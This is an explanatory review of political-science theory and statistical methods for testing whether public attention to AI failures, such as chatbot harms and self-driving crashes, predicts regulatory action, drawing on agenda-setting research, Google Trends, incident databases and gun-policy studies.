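# Do spikes in public attention to AI failures predict regulatory action?

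## How a public failure is thought to lead to a rule

Agenda setting is the process by which some issues and not others gain the attention of the public, the media and government. Political scientists have studied it since the 1970s, often through oil spills, plane crashes and school shootings, and their theories are a natural starting point for studying AI failures. In a familiar sequence, a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice or a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Newspapers report the story, many people search for it, and within days a legislator announces a bill. If a law follows some months later, the scandal may appear to have caused it.

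Most problems never lead to a rule. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, starts from the fact that governments face far more problems than they have the time or money to handle. The questions are then why governments consider some problems and not others, and why so many of the problems they do consider never result in a policy.

An attention spike is a short, sharp rise in searches, news coverage or social media posts about a subject above its usual level. A spike predicts a law only if a law is more likely after it than it would have been anyway. If a legislature had a one-in-three chance of passing an AI law in any given month, the chance of at least one such law in the six months after any date would be about 91 percent (one minus two thirds to the sixth power). A law would therefore follow most scandals within six months even if scandals had no effect on lawmaking.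 In a busy legislature, it is important to check whether the law deals with the same failure type, meaning the same class of AI harm or malfunction, as the story that drew the attention.

### What counts as a response

The answer also depends on what one agrees to call a response. Officials can react to a failure in at least six ways, which differ a great deal in cost and in legal force:

1. A speech. An official condemns the failure or promises to act. This binds nobody, and it falls short of regulatory action.
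2. A bill or an official inquiry. A legislator puts a text forward, or a committee or agency starts asking questions. In the US Congress most bills go no further.
3. Enforcement under old law. A regulator or prosecutor applies a statute that predates the failure, for instance on consumer protection or vehicle safety.
4. A new binding rule. A legislature enacts a statute, or an agency adopts a regulation.
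5. A rule in force. Many laws take effect months or years after their adoption, and until then nobody has to comply.
6. A rule that survives in court. Judges can block a rule, for example because it restricts speech that a constitution protects.

These actions don't always happen in sequence. Enforcement under existing law can begin within days, because nobody has to draft or vote on anything, and it may reduce the pressure for a new statute. The lag, the time between a spike and a regulatory action, therefore depends on which action is measured. The same scandal could be followed by a bill after two weeks and a rule in force after three years.

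A targeted rule is a binding rule whose text addresses the type of failure that drew the attention. The sponsor's statements to the press don't count. A useful check is whether the rule would have applied to the original incident had it been in force. But a broad AI statute may cover almost anything, so some provision must also describe the harm or the conduct. A rule can meet this definition without being effective.

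### From headlines to public concern

The first step is that news coverage is thought to influence which issues the public considers important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) studied voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during one month of the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that the problems voters thought most important were the ones that got the most attention in the news. They were studying salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, as distinct from how serious it is. In a later review, McCombs reports that most comparisons of the media's ranking of issues with the public's give correlations of +0.50 or better, where +1 would be a perfect match. Across the 1960s, the correlation between coverage in news magazines and Americans' answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem was +0.78.

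A correlation like that doesn't show which way the influence runs, since editors also follow their readers. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* judged the evidence mixed ten years after the Chapel Hill study and used experiments for that reason. Even a firm result here would apply only to public opinion, and voters can worry about deepfakes for a year without any official acting.

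Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long public concern lasts and proposed a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery", along with optimism that somebody can fix the problem soon. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost and that part of the problem comes from arrangements many of them like. Cars, for example, cause smog but also get people to work. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart and others get bored, and by then another issue has usually entered the second stage. In the fifth, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

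Agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm tend to outlive it, so the final stage of Downs's cycle differs from the first. Downs gives the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which dated from the early War on Poverty and was still running after poverty had faded as a public issue. He also thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold attention once the dramatic events stop. Many AI harms seem to fit this description, because few people suffer any particular harm and a great many use the products.

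*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs never makes clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. If the public discovers them first, the alarm may pass without a law, but if the government acts first, the law will remain after the enthusiasm fades unless it is repealed.

They then tested the cycle on the US federal government. They used the official government manual to record 2,071 events between 1933 and mid-1982 in which organisations began, ended or replaced one another. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment had no events before the 1960s, and two thirds of its total came in the 1970s. Activity fell after a peak but stayed higher than before it, by 66 percent on average where they could compare the two. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after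 it.

Peters and Hogwood's findings are decent evidence that government activity and public concern move together, and that institutions remain after concern drops. They are much weaker evidence about scandals, because sorting events by decade is too coarse to show what happens in the weeks after a news story, and creating an office is different from making a rule. Attention and government activity can also rise together because something else drives both, as the war did in the 1940s, when 61 percent of the defence events occurred.

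### Streams and windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how policy is made inside government, drawing on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States. Kingdon doubted that governments first notice a problem and then look for a solution. In his multiple streams framework, three streams develop more or less independently. The problem stream consists of whatever people currently see as a problem for government to deal with. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists work on whether or not anybody is asking for them. The politics stream covers elections, public mood and the balance of interest groups. A rule can pass during a policy window, the short period when the three streams coincide.

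A solution may have to exist before attention arrives, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Many policy windows open, but most close without major change. The people who keep proposals ready are policy entrepreneurs, whom Kingdon defined as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). One analyst told Kingdon that such people are like surfers who have to be out on the water, ready to paddle, when the big wave comes (cited in Crossley 2022, *The opening of a policy window*).

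Later writers split the window in two. In the version by Herweg and colleagues (2015), which Signé summarises, a problem is joined to a proposal during an agenda window, and whether the proposal passes is determined during a separate decision window. Party numbers and veto powers matter much more in the decision window. Øvald (2024) adds that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something, and the bargaining comes later. If that is right, a spike in attention could predict speeches and bills well but laws poorly, because the public may have lost interest by the time the bargaining starts.

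In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policy hardly moves for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In their account, a small circle of officials and interests holds a policy monopoly, controlling both how people see an issue and which institutions may deal with it. The monopoly lasts while few outsiders pay attention. When attention rises, it is mostly critical, newcomers find a committee or court that will hear them, and the monopoly can collapse quickly. In a later volume, Baumgartner and Jones describe dramatic changes as a regular feature of American politics, even though most issues are in a routine phase most of the time.

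Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is civilian nuclear power. They found that the closed circle around it had already broken up by 1974 and that the civilian option was by then practically dead, as Birkland (2019) recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which many people believe ended the expansion of the American industry, happened five years later, in 1979.

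It is uncertain how far this theory applies to AI. Many countries had little AI policy for anyone to monopolise, and introducing a first rule is different from replacing an old one. The closest parallels are probably in established fields that AI has entered, such as vehicle safety.

### Events that focus attention

Thomas Birkland's work addresses the question most directly because it starts with the event. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. This last condition matters because it leaves officials no head start in managing the story.

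Birkland includes the word "potential" because, he says, nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects have shown. His own work looked for those effects over the following two years. But if only events that had effects count as focusing events, it is true by definition that focusing events have effects. To avoid this circularity, a study of AI would have to list the failures before looking for rules that followed.

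The definition also leaves out a good deal. A robotaxi crash has a date and a street corner. A hiring program that turns down slightly too many older applicants has neither, though it may harm more people. Birkland takes up Kingdon's comparison of planes and cars: flying is safer, but a crash kills many people in one place at one moment, and so aviation gets the focusing events. Accidents close together in time also reinforce each other. Every mention of air accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within months. (Repetition can also make a risk seem likelier than it is, which scholars call an availability cascade.)

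Harm and publicity are not enough on their own to produce a rule. Signé reports Birkland's 1998 finding that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Environmental groups mobilised after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. They appeared before congressional committees much more often than before the spill and named particular spills. Oil companies' representatives appeared less often than before and talked about spills in general. After Three Mile Island, where there was no visible damage to film, the nuclear industry was far more willing to testify, and argued that the accident proved its safety systems worked.

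Birkland now argues that an event at first multiplies explanations and proposed responses, rather than clarifying the causes of a problem and so narrowing the debate, as he had earlier supposed. These become fewer, he says, as people discover which ones are unaffordable, unconstitutional or lack the votes to pass. Defenders of the existing arrangement know this, and often need only wait for the proposals to fail.

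Two of his cases illustrate how a rule can fail to match the failure that prompted it, either because lawmakers use proposals already written for other purposes or because they are unable to address the cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act before any commission had studied what went wrong, and many if not most of its provisions had been on conservatives' wish lists for years. Aviation law did address passenger screening and cockpit doors, the two weaknesses the hijackers had used, but it also included many older ideas about airport security. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress enacted tougher penalties and paid for school security, largely because it had the power and the votes to do so. The paper is a conference draft, and its author picked the cases from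 his own earlier research to illustrate an argument, so they cannot show how often such mismatches happen.

### What the theories imply for AI

The entries in the table below are inferences from the accounts of Kingdon, Downs and the others, who were not writing about AI. The table leaves out the Chapel Hill study because it traces effects only as far as public opinion.

| Theory | How soon should a rule come? | Should it match the failure? | What happens when attention fades? |
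|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Early, before the costs sink in, or probably not at all | Probably, since people want that problem solved | Few new rules, but existing ones and their agencies remain |
| Multiple streams | Quickly if a draft is ready; otherwise the window closes | Only as far as the waiting draft fits | Proposals wait for the next window |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Nothing for years, then several changes close together | Loosely, since the change is in who decides and how they see the issue | The new arrangement settles in and becomes hard to move |
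| Focusing events | Within about two years, if organised groups take up the event | As far as those groups and the legislature's powers allow | Defenders of the existing arrangement gain the advantage |

A law that passes soon after a scandal may not have originated with it. Legislators can rarely draft, negotiate and pass a complicated statute in six weeks, so a lag that short often means somebody had written the text before the scandal. The date of the first draft may therefore be better evidence of the scandal's influence than the date of the vote.

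The theories also differ on what happens to a bill once public attention fades. On a simple reading of Downs, a bill that has not passed by then is less likely to pass, while on Kingdon's account it can wait for a later opportunity. If AI bills regularly pass long after searches have returned to normal, then either the timing of the decision window doesn't depend on public attention, or public interest was never the reason the bills passed.

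### Four rival answers

If spikes in public attention and targeted rules are correlated, that might be enough for a forecaster. But anyone deciding whether to publicise a failure or draft a bill needs to know why they are correlated, and there are at least four possible explanations.

Public attention to a failure may cause regulation. People become alarmed, and officials who share the alarm or fear losing their seats write a rule they would not otherwise have written. If so, drafting should begin after the spike in attention, and failures that did comparable harm without making the news should mostly not lead to rules.

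Attention may instead affect only the timing of rules that were already on the way. A draft exists and its sponsors are waiting, so the scandal determines only when it passes. If so, drafts should predate the failure, and an equally large spike in a field where nobody has prepared anything should produce no rule. This explanation is closer to the previous one than it seems, because the difference is whether the bill would eventually have passed without the scandal. Kingdon's framework allows for both, and the record of a single case often won't show which one occurred.

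The spread of AI may also drive both attention and rules, with neither causing the other. As more people use AI, more things go wrong, reporters write more about it, and legislators get more letters from constituents and more briefings from experts. Attention and rules would then rise together, much as defence agencies and public concern did in the 1940s. If this is the main explanation, rules should also appear for types of failure that never had a spike in attention, and the link between attention and rules should weaken after accounting for the general growth of AI.

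The last possibility is that public attention follows political action, as when a senator's hearing, a campaign group's alarming report or a prosecutor's lawsuit sets off the headlines and searches. Birkland's definition excludes such events by requiring that the main players could not have planned them, but a graph of search traffic includes both kinds. Companies can also influence which problems get attention. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose argument Signé reports, call the big technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote some AI problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. A bill or campaign that is older than the spike would be a sign of this reversed order. The order would be easy to miss in monthly figures, since a hearing on the 3rd and a surge of searches on the 5th fall in the same month.

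## How to measure attention and regulation, and test the link

To tell these four explanations apart, researchers need dated records of public attention and official action, precise enough to show whether a hearing came before or after a rise in searches. Search figures, news counts, incident databases and legislative archives each provide part of this information. Their flaws matter more for short spikes than for slow trends, because one bad reading can look like a spike or hide one.

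### Search data

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how the popularity of a search term has changed since 2004. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, reviewed 360 studies from the years up to 2021 and found that 60 percent of them used it to measure salience. Google doesn't publish the number of searches. It draws a sample, works out what share of all searches in a place and period were for the term, and rescales the shares so that the highest one in the chosen window equals 100:

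index = 100 × (share at that time ÷ highest share in the window)

Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* demonstrates the effect by widening a graph from one year to five, which moves the peak to another date. A later, larger spike also shrinks every earlier one, as these invented numbers show:

| Month | Searches per million | Index if the window ends in June | Index if the window ends in December |
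|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 2 | 5 | below 1 |
| March scandal | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| November scandal | 800 | not in the window | 100 |

In the longer window, the March scandal scores only as high as an ordinary month did in the shorter one. A researcher who counts any score above 50 as a spike would detect the scandal in July but miss it at the end of the year. Researchers should instead define a spike relative to the term's usual level, and March was 20 times that level. But the index has only whole numbers, and Moon and Barlev (2026) warn that a huge spike can push all other days below 1 and erase the differences between them. One remedy is to download short overlapping windows and join them. Google (2025) has also begun testing an interface that keeps one scale across requests, though it opened to a limited number of developers and its data go back only about five years.

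Google Trends also gives less detail for longer time windows. It provides daily figures for windows of up to 270 days, weekly figures for up to five years, and monthly figures beyond that. A ten-year study of AI laws therefore gets only monthly data by default.

Google Trends data are also less reliable for rare search terms. Google draws a new sample of searches each day, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. It reports a zero when too few people searched for a term to pass its privacy threshold. Moon and Barlev repeated their requests on six days and measured how well the results agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. Series without zeros scored 0.95 on average. Series with up to 10 percent zeros scored 0.73, and those with more than half zeros scored 0.06, which makes them useless. *Reliability of Google Trends*, a study of searches in Italy during the pandemic,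 found that the correlation between regional search figures and COVID-19 infections changed substantially depending on the day the figures were downloaded. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that this noise can look like a one-off spike for rare terms, so an apparent spike in searches about a local AI scandal in a small state could easily be noise.

Google has also changed how it collects the data. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) lists changes in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and reports that zeros in its own dataset rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024. *Infodemiologists Beware* found that a new sampling strategy from 1 January 2022 made later figures from Google's research interface hard to compare with older ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so studies that compare searches before and after its release will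 have this problem if they use data from before 2022.

Even a perfect count of searches would not show what people meant by them. Someone may search for "deepfake" because they are alarmed or curious, or because they want to make one. People also use different words for the same thing. Hölzl and colleagues give the example of "coronavirus", "covid" and "pandemic", and a worried parent might search for "fake nudes" instead of "deepfake". Search counts also miss questions that people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. Most of the studies in the review did not check whether their search terms measured what they were supposed to measure.

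### News counts

News archives record what editors published, which is closer to what officials see in their morning briefings. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is a free archive that scans online news worldwide and sorts the articles automatically. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI harms into incidents. *Event Registry data*, an OECD note on its broader collection of AI news, describes a typical method. Software picks out articles about AI with certain keywords in the title or abstract, and groups articles covering the same news into one "event". It then scores each article as positive, neutral or negative from its first five sentences, using a word list designed for social media.

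A raw count of articles can rise because the archive has added outlets or because 300 websites reprinted one agency story. Dividing by the total number of articles helps correct for added outlets, and grouping articles into events helps correct for reprints. Keyword searches also pick up coverage of regulation, since an article about a deepfake bill contains the same words as an article about a deepfake. A burst of lawmaking will therefore show up as a burst of attention to AI failures. A study that doesn't separate the two kinds of article will find a link between attention and regulation partly because its measure of attention includes coverage of regulation.

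Coverage is also a poor guide to harm. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of disasters focuses heavily on earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less on floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. If AI news works the same way, crashes and fake videos will dominate the counts even if slower harms do more damage. This bias is a serious problem only if the counts are used to measure failures rather than attention.

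### Incident databases

Incident databases are public catalogues of reported AI harms, and their editors usually work from news stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database, with about 5,000 reports, and the AIAAIC repository, with more than 4,500 (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *RiskNet*). One incident can have many reports, so these totals are a poor measure of how many incidents occurred.

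The yearly figures are also unreliable. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a 2022 drop in the AI Incident Database's intake to data collection rather than to a real decline in incidents. They add that the total number of incidents cannot be worked out from the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that media-based figures are probably too low and that the database's editors keep revising past years. A researcher should therefore save a dated copy of the data before starting.

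RiskNet replaces much of the manual work with software, and its sources include 674 million news articles from 2022 to 2025. To count as an incident, a report must identify an actor, a type of event and an AI system, plus a time or a place. These conditions are sensible for matching reports to each other, but they favour sudden events in a specific place, as Birkland's definition does.

More importantly for testing the link, these catalogues rarely include failures that no journalist noticed. They therefore contain few failures that did similar harm without drawing attention, which a researcher needs for comparison.

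### Records of rules

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, collects laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI. Trained readers label each text using 77 labels for risks, harms, policy tools, incentives and sectors, which Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. The archive also records when a text was introduced, which helps researchers check whether a draft came before a scandal. When two teams labelled the same 21 texts, their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the label with the lowest agreement scored 0.43.

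When AGORA launched in July 2024, it had 168 fully labelled texts, 140 of which were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The team had given priority to adopted rules over proposals and aimed to include all federal rules enacted from 2020 to 2023. AGORA therefore suits questions about what Congress and the agencies adopted in those years, but at launch it was much less suitable for measuring how often state bills fail. It also leaves out general laws that predate modern AI, so a count based on it would miss a prosecutor's use of an old consumer protection statute the week after a scandal.

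The labels are broader than a single type of failure. "Harm to physical health/safety" could fit a robotaxi crash, a faulty medical device or a chatbot's advice on drugs. In 2024 the labels applied to whole texts, some of which had more than 40 labels. A researcher would still have to read the provisions to find targeted rules.

Most AI legislation in the United States starts in the states, and the National Conference of State Legislatures and several other organisations track it. Arnold and colleagues complain that existing trackers tend not to explain which documents they include, and that many seem to be updated irregularly. Counts of state bills can also be misleading because the same text may appear in both chambers under two numbers, legislators reintroduce last year's failed bills, and a tracker that searches for "artificial intelligence" will pick up a budget with one line about it.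 Bills partly reflect what legislators want to be seen doing, so they are worth counting separately from laws.

### Correlation and forecasts

The simplest test is to check whether monthly searches and laws are correlated. For AI they almost certainly are, because both have risen for years, but sales of AI chips have also risen and would correlate with laws too. Comparing month-to-month changes removes much of the shared growth, and comparing searches in one month with laws three or six months later allows for a lag. Neither step rules out a third factor, such as the release of a powerful new model, that raises searches in the spring and laws in the autumn.

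A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks a narrower question. Laws tend to come in runs, so last month's laws already help to forecast this month's. Does adding last month's searches improve the forecast? In its simplest form the model is

laws this month = a + b × (laws last month) + c × (searches last month) + error

and the test is whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does, attention "Granger-causes" laws, which is an unfortunate name for a result about prediction. People may search for a bill because they know the vote is next month, and their searches would then improve the forecast without having any influence on the vote.

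A vector autoregression extends this to several series at once. It has separate equations for searches, news and laws, each using the past values of all three. A researcher can therefore also test whether laws predict searches, and trace how a one-time jump in searches would affect all three series over the following months. With weekly or daily data, it is a good way to detect the fourth explanation, in which politicians start the story.

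The method needs a lot of data. With three series and four months of history, each equation has 12 coefficients and a constant to estimate, and five years of monthly figures leave only 56 usable months. Most of those months may have no new laws on a given type of failure. Legislative calendars add false lags, because a scandal in July can't lead to a state law in August if the legislature is out until January. Researchers may also be tempted to keep testing until they find a link. Testing ten failure types with five search terms each takes 50 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold two or three will look significant by luck.

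### Event studies and the base rate

An event study lines up AI failures so that each one happens on day zero, then compares official action before and after. It needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bills rise from four a year to seven in states with a scandal, and from four to six in other states. The growth elsewhere accounts for two of the three extra bills, leaving one that the scandal may have caused. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences.

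Leaving out the comparison is especially misleading when laws are common. Each row of the following example, also invented, shows how many of 20 attention spikes are followed by a law within 90 days, treated as three independent months.

| What counts as a response | Chance in any month | Chance within 90 days of any date | Expected by luck after 20 spikes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake law in any of 50 states | 80% | 99% | 19.8 | 20 |
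| A deepfake law in the state where the failure happened | 3.2% | 9% | 1.8 | 6 |
| A law on AI hacking tools in any state | 5% | 14% | 2.9 | 9 |

The 99 percent is one minus 0.2 cubed, so the record in the top row is no better than 20 random dates would produce. The middle row uses the same laws and scandals but looks only at the home state, where a law in any given month is unlikely (if all states are alike, each needs a 3.2 percent chance for the national figure to reach 80 percent). Six laws is more than three times the expected number, and the probability of getting six or more by luck alone is below 1 percent. The 45 percent success rate in the last row is far stronger evidence than the 100 percent rate in the top row.

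Real base rates are harder to estimate. Many legislatures pass most of their laws in a few months of the year, so a February spike should be compared with other Februaries. Windows can also overlap, so one law can count as the response to two scandals. Twenty 90-day windows total 1,800 days, so some must overlap if all the spikes fall within four years.

### Starting from the laws

Many accounts of AI regulation start with a law and look back for the scandal behind it. Suppose 100 failures each draw a spike in attention, and eight of them lead to a targeted rule. Someone who studies only those eight rules will find a spike before each one and may conclude that spikes lead to rules. The study leaves out the other 92 spikes and all the failures that drew no attention. If eight in a hundred of those unnoticed failures also led to rules, then spikes did not make rules more likely.

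A proper test needs cases of all four combinations: a spike with a rule, a spike with no rule, a rule with no spike, and neither. The available records make this hard, since incident databases miss AI failures that drew little attention and AGORA has favoured adopted rules. Case studies of famous laws can still show how a scandal affected a bill, for instance whether the sponsor rewrote it, but not how often scandals have that effect.

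### Mass shootings and gun bills

The closest model for a study of AI failures and state laws comes from gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses data on 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, along with 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws in all 50 states. It compares each state before and after a shooting with states that had none, allowing for national trends and for whether the legislature was in session. This comparison works because shootings are close to random in time and place. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables checked, only unemployment was related to where shootings happened, and it pushed the number of bills in the opposite direction.

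A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills in the state by 15 percent over the next year, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. The number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in states with Republican-controlled legislatures and did not change significantly under Democratic control. Shootings in general did not lead to more laws tightening restrictions, although that estimate is imprecise. Shootings with ten or more deaths did lead to more of these laws, in 11 state-years of data.

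Attention seems to partly explain the extra bills. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but each mass-shooting death had roughly the same effect on bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Each hour of gun-related coverage on the main evening news programmes after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills. Deadlier shootings get more coverage, though, so Luca and colleagues could not separate the effect of the coverage from that of the deaths.

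Pairs of readers agreed on how to classify a law only 52 percent of the time. The results on loosening and tightening gun laws rest on the 37 percent of laws that both readers placed clearly in one direction. The method also misses any response that all states shared. The politics may have changed since 2014. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control had become better organised and would be ready with specific policies whenever the issue made news.

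For AI, the study suggests that a spike in attention predicts bills better than laws, and does little to predict whether a law will tighten or loosen regulation. A scandal could plausibly lead one legislature to restrict chatbots and another to shield their makers from lawsuits, depending on who is in charge and which groups are organised. Counting both as "regulation after a scandal" would hide that difference.

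The design itself transfers less well to AI. A shooting happens in one state, while a chatbot is available in all of them and its failures make national news, which leaves few unaffected states for comparison. AI failures are also less random. Robotaxis crash where regulators have let them operate, so the rules partly determine where the failures occur. It might be better to compare failures that happened with ones that nearly did. In *Sticking to One's Guns*, Yousaf (2021) compared successful mass shootings with failed ones and got results similar to the main estimate, a loss of 1.7 percentage points in the county's Republican vote share. An AI version could compare self-driving cars that hit someone with those that narrowly missed, if companies reported both.

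### Disasters and crowded news

Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found a way to separate coverage from severity, which Luca and colleagues couldn't do. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the victims in India got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm in India had struck on a quieter news day. It made the news, and the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later.

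Eisensee and Strömberg looked for this pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10 percent of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about 19 percent. Disasters in the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief. Controlling for the numbers killed and affected reduced the difference to 13 to 16 points, which shows how much of a raw correlation can come from severity alone.

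To isolate the effect of coverage, the study used two things that crowd out disaster news but have no bearing on how badly people need help: the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories. When the top stories took up 2.4 extra minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. If busy news affected relief only by displacing coverage, then about three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief as a result (3 divided by 4). This method is called instrumental variables. The full calculation, with both measures and controls for severity, estimates that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points.

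That figure applies only to marginal disasters, those that make the news on a slow day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have brought relief with or without television, and many small landslides would have brought none either way. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points. The estimate of 68 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 25, and using the Olympics alone gives an impossible 110. Officials watch the Olympics too, and may be distracted by them. The results held up without the four most political Games and without the busiest third of news days, which makes distraction a less likely explanation.

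This is good evidence that coverage itself can change what a government does, and that the link between coverage and government action isn't always a by-product of severity or of politicians feeding stories to the press. But the decision was unusually easy. An ambassador could declare a disaster within days, without a vote, and release up to $25,000. The nearest equivalents in AI policy are opening an inquiry or sending a company a warning letter. A statute needs a majority and months of bargaining, so it would pass long after the slow news day.

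The effect on marginal disasters suggests studying middling AI failures that broke during an election week or a quiet August, since a chatbot linked to several deaths will probably get an official response whatever else is in the news. Finding enough of these cases would be difficult. Crowded news changed the chance of coverage by only about 4 percentage points, so among 200 AI failures it would keep roughly eight out of the news, too few for a reliable estimate. Eisensee and Strömberg's list of disasters relied on official figures where possible and included the nine in ten that American television ignored. The main AI incident databases draw on news reports, so they may be missing the failures that other news crowded out.

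## Statistical tests of public attention and AI policy

Nobody has yet done for AI laws what Luca and colleagues did for gun laws. The closest study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), tests an earlier step, which is whether politicians talk about AI more when the public does. It uses tweets from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A few later studies look at AI laws, but they measure public attention only roughly or leave it out.

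### Tweets by the public and by Congress

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". Schiff used a keyword search to identify three frames, or ways of presenting the issue, in these messages. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, and the competition frame presents it as a contest with China. The ethics frame covers bias, inequality, transparency, human rights and safety. A message could have several frames or none.

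The main test compares weekly totals. In a week when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a swing of roughly the usual size, members of Congress sent 1.49 more tweets about AI than their baseline of 6.66. That is an increase of 22.4 percent, and chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The results for the separate frames were weaker:

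| Subject of the messages | Congress's weekly baseline | Increase when the public tweets more | Increase when the *Times* publishes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |

Most public failures of AI, such as a biased hiring program or a fatal crash, would fall under ethics. The ethics row is therefore the most relevant here, and its result is not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing Congress's attention to the ethics of AI.

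The data are compatible with the public having no effect on congressional tweets about ethics, but also with an effect as large as the one for innovation. The 95 percent range for the ethics effect, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −5 to +31 percent. With about two such tweets a week, the study could only have detected a strong link.

The ethics frame is also an imprecise proxy for failures. It would probably include a tweet announcing a company's new ethics principles, and it would miss an angry tweet about a self-driving car without the hashtag. Schiff suspects that people who tweet about AI in general differ from the academics and campaigners who focus on its ethics.

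### Who moved first?

An equivalent rise in congressional tweets was associated with only a 2.4 percent rise in public tweets. Schiff takes the gap between 22.4 and 2.4 percent as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress, but the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Both tests compare the two groups within the same week, so they rely on nearly the same correlation, and their p-values are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002). Congress's count of about seven tweets a week also varies far more, in percentage terms, than the public's count of 31,000. The same correlation will therefore tend to produce a large percentage effect for Congress and a small one for the public, whichever moved first.

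There is a smaller doubt about the baseline of 6.66 tweets a week. Over three years, 1,477 tweets average about 9.5 a week. If the baseline is meant to be a plain average, it should be closer to 9.5, and the increase would be about 16 percent.

A vector autoregression, which uses earlier weeks to predict later ones, better tests whose attention changed first. Schiff ran one on attention to AI from the public, Congress and the *Times*, using two weeks of history. Public tweets accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no comparable effect on the public. The newspaper's effect on Congress was borderline. The public's effect again appeared for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. This is decent evidence that the Twitter users who discussed AI were slightly ahead of Congress in those years.

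Evidence that public tweets predict congressional ones doesn't show that they influenced Congress. Schiff points out that the models leave out focusing events. Suppose police arrest the wrong man because of a facial recognition error. People who follow AI might tweet about it the same day, while a senator's office takes a week to agree on a statement. Public tweets would then predict congressional ones in the model, even though both were reactions to the arrest. Including the *Times* should catch some of these cases, but one newspaper's coverage is only a rough measure of events.

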